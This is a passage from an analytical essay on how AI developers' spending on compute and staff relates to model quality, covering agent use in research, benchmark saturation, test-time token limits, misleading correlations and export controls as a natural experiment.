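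The leading American companies also pay junior researchers twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI suggests that this is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Higher pay helps the American companies choose whom to hire, but it doesn't prove that their researchers are better, since local competition also affects wages.

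Salaries account for a fairly small part of the difference between budgets. In 2024, OpenAI spent about eight times as much on research compute per employee as the $350,000 a junior research scientist earns there. If every employee had earned that much, halving the payroll would have paid for only about 6% more research compute. A developer can save money by staying small, but not nearly enough to pay for a cluster like OpenAI's.

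### Buying research labour with compute

AI agents are starting to blur the line between the two inputs. An agent that writes code or monitors a training run does a researcher's work, but the developer pays for it in compute. Whitfill and Wu describe the extreme case, in which AI can fully replace a human researcher:

research labour = human researchers + (efficiency × inference compute) / compute needed to run one AI researcher

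A company with 100 employees and plenty of chips could then have more research labour than one with 1,000 employees and few chips.

Developers are still some way from that, but their use of agents is growing quickly. In mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. By October this had risen to $2,400, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). At that rate, 250 working days of use would come to $600,000, more than a junior research scientist's pay. The fourfold rise fits the growth rate Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI's real cost is lower than the list price, and it counts managers and infrastructure engineers as researchers.

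The labour OpenAI gets for this money is better at some tasks than others. In August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, but an agent's day isn't necessarily worth as much as a person's. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. People still choose which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

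Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development work, as Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means that the AI does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. The share was under 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. Claude did none of the measured work fully on its own, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

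The 26% is a share of the work, not of the progress, and Anthropic relied on its own model to grade itself. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this limit by dividing research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do, and treating the two as complements. More efficient AI does more of its own tasks with the same compute, but the human tasks still limit the pace of research. More capable AI can take over some of the human tasks. A small team with cheap but mediocre agents would therefore be held back fairly soon by its lack of people.

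In one scenario from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as The Decoder summarises it, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At Anthropic, the shortage has already shifted to people who can review AI-written code.

Such a company would have few employees but a large budget. In OpenAI's August figures, the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day and the next four-tenths more than $600, so the average was at least $940 per person. That is about $300 for each day of agent work. If an agent's day were as useful as a person's, adding 9,900 agents to a staff of 100 would cost about $750 million a year at list prices, five times what MiniMax spent on all its research compute. If prices fell 13-fold in a year, the rate Roodman found, the same agents would then cost less than $60 million a year, but by then the leaders could afford more agents or better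 ones.

Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other bottlenecks. If researchers and experiments are complements, a developer with few chips would gain little from thousands of agents because it would lack the compute to test their ideas. Epoch AI points out that the leaders can also run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

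## What goes wrong when budgets are compared with model quality?

Comparisons between small and large developers depend on test scores, and models with similar scores can differ greatly in ability. Spending figures have problems too. Even if both were accurate, they would not show whether spending caused the difference in quality.

### Benchmarks that are too easy or too hard

A benchmark saturates when the best models get nearly everything right. According to the curve Epoch AI fits to ARC-AGI, a model that improves from 140 to 150 on the capability index should go from 25% to 72% on the puzzles, while one that improves from 160 to 170 should go only from 95% to 99%. The same gain in ability raises the score by 47 percentage points in the first case and about four in the second.

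Several difficult tests reached this stage in 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A successor trained with ten times the compute could add at most two points on FrontierMath, so the extra money would appear to have bought almost nothing on a chart of budget against score. Ho and colleagues point out that some benchmarks contain faulty questions, so the real maximum can be below 100%.

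Very hard benchmarks bunch scores near zero. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, whose 91 tasks come from simulated office projects lasting several weeks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, or about three of them. Even a much weaker model can score at most 3 percentage points lower.

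### Familiar tests and unfamiliar work

Developers can also train a model for the tests they expect it to face. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a pupil to pass the SAT, the American university entrance test. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are especially likely to do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. For example, voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that need a lot of knowledge. If followers rely more on distillation than leaders do, familiar benchmarks will overstate how close the followers are to the frontier.

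Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem by giving models work that its staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. Its graders used the standards they apply to employees. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong reported in November that, among newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch AI's index. None of the six models in the test met the employee standard on any task.

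OpenAI and Anthropic were getting equally good models for their money according to the index, but judged by tasks from Epoch AI's own work, Anthropic was well ahead on a smaller budget. Those tasks and standards come from a single employer, though, and the two models rank in the opposite order on GDPx, SemiAnalysis' benchmark of 206 professional tasks. Kan and colleagues gave GPT-6.2 Astra 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%.

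That lead of 2.9 points amounts to about six tasks, and much of it may come from one field, alignment. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes SemiAnalysis as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. If GDPx's 11 fields counted equally, alignment would account for 2.6 of the 2.9 points. Safety filters also lower both models' scores by blocking some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Kan and colleagues therefore made a second ranking that excludes those two fields and alignment and gives partial credit for unfinished work. OpenAI also came first in that ranking.

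Narrower tests can produce stranger rankings. On the 50 tax assignments in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8% of attempts, behind Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 6% and SpaceX's Grok 4.7 at 5%. The gap between Muse Wonder and GPT-6 Astra is worth less than one assignment, so this test alone doesn't show that Meta's and SpaceX's spending has put them ahead of OpenAI.

Comparisons can also mislead when they treat models with similar names as the same model. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 led Epoch AI's index with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from real freelance projects, where human judges decided whether a paying client would accept the work. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The freelance test used the ordinary GPT-5.5, which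 is weaker than the Pro version, and this could explain part of why Fable 5's lead was larger there than on the index.

### How much compute the test allows

Most tests of AI agents stop a model after a set number of tokens, which can hide some of what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute ran the same models on the same tasks with a range of limits. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the short hacking tasks were solved only with a limit of 10 million tokens or more. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

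A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because an agent needs more tokens for tasks that take a person longer. AISI found that the number of tokens needed grows roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

AISI also estimated time horizons for hacking, defined as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. At the frontier, the horizon was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the limit also affects how fast the field appears to move. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months, AISI's earlier estimate,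 to about 2.9 months.

A low token limit can therefore make the leaders' advantage look too small, and unequal limits can reverse a ranking. One recent model in AISI's data had a time horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. It was well behind the frontier at equal limits, but with 50 million tokens it would beat a frontier model limited to 2.5 million.

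More tokens don't improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

Commercial models have effort settings that work in a similar way, and the choice of setting can determine which model ranks first. Mowshowitz points out that Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' index only at its "max" setting. At "xhigh", one step down, it scores 62, the same as its closest rivals. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the leading score of 65 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and that the model generated almost four times as many tokens as the median competitor.

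The highest settings can be very expensive for what they add. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) asked GPT-6.2 Astra for the same drawing at three settings. It cost 12 cents at "high", 18 cents at "xhigh" and 89 cents at "max". Anthropic's three-point lead on the index may therefore reflect the compute the testers paid for as much as Anthropic's research spending.

### Why a correlation can mislead

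Even if every score were accurate and every model had the same limit, budgets and scores could still be related for reasons other than the effect of money on models.

AI companies attract more money once their models succeed. Anthropic's compute spending grew fastest after its models had caught up with OpenAI's. Matching its best model of the summer with its third-quarter spending would therefore attribute the model to money that Anthropic had not yet spent when it trained the model.

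Spending and capability also both rise over time. Suppose a developer's spending doubles one year, quadruples the next, then doubles and quadruples again, while its score rises by 14, 10, 14 and 10 points. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of spending is about 0.99, yet the score rises less in the years when spending grows faster. Comparing yearly changes instead of yearly totals would show this, but public records of frontier spending cover only a few years.

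Charts of released models leave out the failures. Meta held back Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, so there is no score to plot against its training compute. Suppose four developers each spend $1 billion on a training run. Two of the models score ten points higher than their predecessors, and the other two are no better and stay unreleased. The average gain across all four is five points, but the released models show a gain of ten. Charts can also understate a developer's capability if it keeps its strongest model private.

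New data centres take time to affect model quality. OpenAI announced Stargate, its data-centre programme, in January 2025. GPT-6 Astra, which the newsletter Latent Space called the first model from Stargate, came out 20 months later, in September 2026. By that account, none of the models OpenAI released in 2025 came from Stargate, so comparing them with that year's Stargate spending would not show what the spending achieved.

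There are also very few frontier developers. A correlation of 0.6 needs about a dozen independent cases to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Adding more models from the same companies doesn't solve this, because one company's models share its staff, data and methods. When Ho and colleagues compared the ten best models of late 2025, all ten were within about four months' progress of one another, and several came from the same developers.

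### Four invented developers

In the table, spending on research compute raises a developer's score a year later, though other factors also affect the score. Developer W rents its chips and has the best model. Developer Z, which is furthest behind, more than quadruples its research compute in 2026 to catch up. Z's parent company also owns large data centres that run a social network.

| Developer | Score, end of 2026 | Research compute, 2025 | Research compute, 2026 | Capital expenditure, 2025 |
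|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 160 | $8 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| X | 157 | $4 billion | $8 billion | $30 billion |
| Y | 154 | $6 billion | $12 billion | $10 billion |
| Z | 151 | $3 billion | $14 billion | $70 billion |
| Correlation with score | | +0.76 | −0.80 | −0.78 |

Developers that spent more on research compute the year before have better models. Using the same year's research compute reverses the result, because the developers that are behind have raised their spending the most. Using 2025 capital expenditure instead of 2025 research compute also reverses it, because capital expenditure leaves out W's spending on rented chips and includes Z's spending on its social network. Every number in the table is correct, so checking them would not reveal that a comparison used the wrong year or spending measure.

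Even the right column is weak evidence, because with four developers a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Excluding W lowers the correlation with 2025 research compute from 0.76 to 0.33.

### What would come closer to a test of cause

A better test needs a change in compute that is unrelated to how good a developer's models are. The closest large-scale example is the US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. They separate compute from money, since a Chinese developer may be able to afford chips that it can't legally buy. If compute matters a great deal, Chinese models should have fallen further behind as the restrictions took effect.

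Restrictions on chip exports to China haven't clearly widened the capability gap between American and Chinese developers. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that this gap had stayed about the same, even though the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that the gap in total compute hadn't changed much either. If so, we can't yet tell from the restrictions how a large loss of compute would affect capability, because Chinese developers haven't suffered one relative to their American competitors. They have obtained some smuggled chips and rented others through cloud companies.

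The restrictions are an imperfect experiment in other ways too. They began a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so there are hardly any earlier Chinese chatbots to compare with later ones. The US government also targeted China partly because of its progress in AI. Chinese developers responded by inventing methods that need less compute, and during the same years they learned to build reasoning models and trained on American models' outputs. A steady gap could mean that compute matters little, or that these other changes made up for the lost compute.

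The next few years may provide a better test. American developers will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips, which Epoch AI thinks could widen the compute gap. Epoch AI also expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to improve its products substantially by 2030, but finds that the restrictions limit the company's most important ways of increasing computing power. If the compute gap grows several-fold but Chinese models stay half a year behind, the case that compute is the main cause will be much weaker.

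Sudden access to rented capacity is another possible test. A developer that orders a new data centre waits a year or more, but the chips that SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to rent to Anthropic were already installed. Lee reported that Anthropic's best score on Epoch AI's index had risen to 164 by September. That was at most three points above Fable 5's score in June. Three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace would add about three and a half points, so the chips produced no visible jump.

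Anthropic's rental of chips from SpaceX is a poor test of whether more compute leads to better models. A few months may have been too short for an improvement to appear, and Anthropic needed much of the new capacity to serve customers. It also rented the chips because its models were popular, so the extra compute was partly a result of their quality. SpaceX's loss of the chips is no better as a test, since it rented out capacity partly because Grok was behind. An accidental change in compute would be more informative. For example, if a late power connection delayed one developer's data centre by six months, researchers could compare its next models with those of a competitor whose site opened on time. Nobody appears to have published such a study of a frontier developer.

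Controlled experiments give the clearest evidence of cause, though they answer narrower questions. Scaling experiments show that more training compute lowers a model's loss when the method stays the same. AISI's tests changed only the token limit, so they show that extra compute during inference causes better results in software and hacking, but hardly any improvement on HealthBench.

These experiments don't show what a larger company budget would buy. Meta's Llama 3.1 models are among the largest that outsiders can compare while holding the method roughly constant, and the biggest of them took about a twenty-fifth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. Holding the method constant also excludes the search for better methods, one of the main things developers spend money on. A closer test would give equally skilled research teams different amounts of compute and compare the models they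 produced. That would be expensive with human teams, but a developer could run identical copies of an AI research agent with different budgets. These agents still struggle with open-ended research, so the result might not apply to people.

### What a sound comparison should state

Five details are the minimum a reader needs to judge a comparison of spending with model quality:

- **Spending:** whether the figure is for a final training run, research compute, all compute or capital expenditure.
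- **Period:** when the developer spent the money, and how long before the model's release.
- **Model:** the exact version and its effort setting.
- **Tasks:** what the test covers, how many tasks it has, whether developers could have trained for it and how large the error range is.
- **Test compute:** the tokens, money or time allowed per task, and whether every model had the same.

Few published comparisons give all five, and the last is most often missing. OpenAI gives part of it for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The newer model took less time, so a longer time allowance can't explain its higher score.

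The table applies the same standard to the near-tie between Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026.

| Detail | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | All compute, including inference: $3.3 billion | All compute, including inference: about $7.9 billion |
| Period | January–March 2026 | January–March 2026 |
| Model | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Tasks | Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks: 161 | The same index: 160 |
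| Test compute | Varies between benchmarks | Varies between benchmarks |

These figures don't show that Anthropic's research was twice as efficient as OpenAI's, because the spending includes the cost of serving customers and the index does not adjust for how much compute each model used in the tests.
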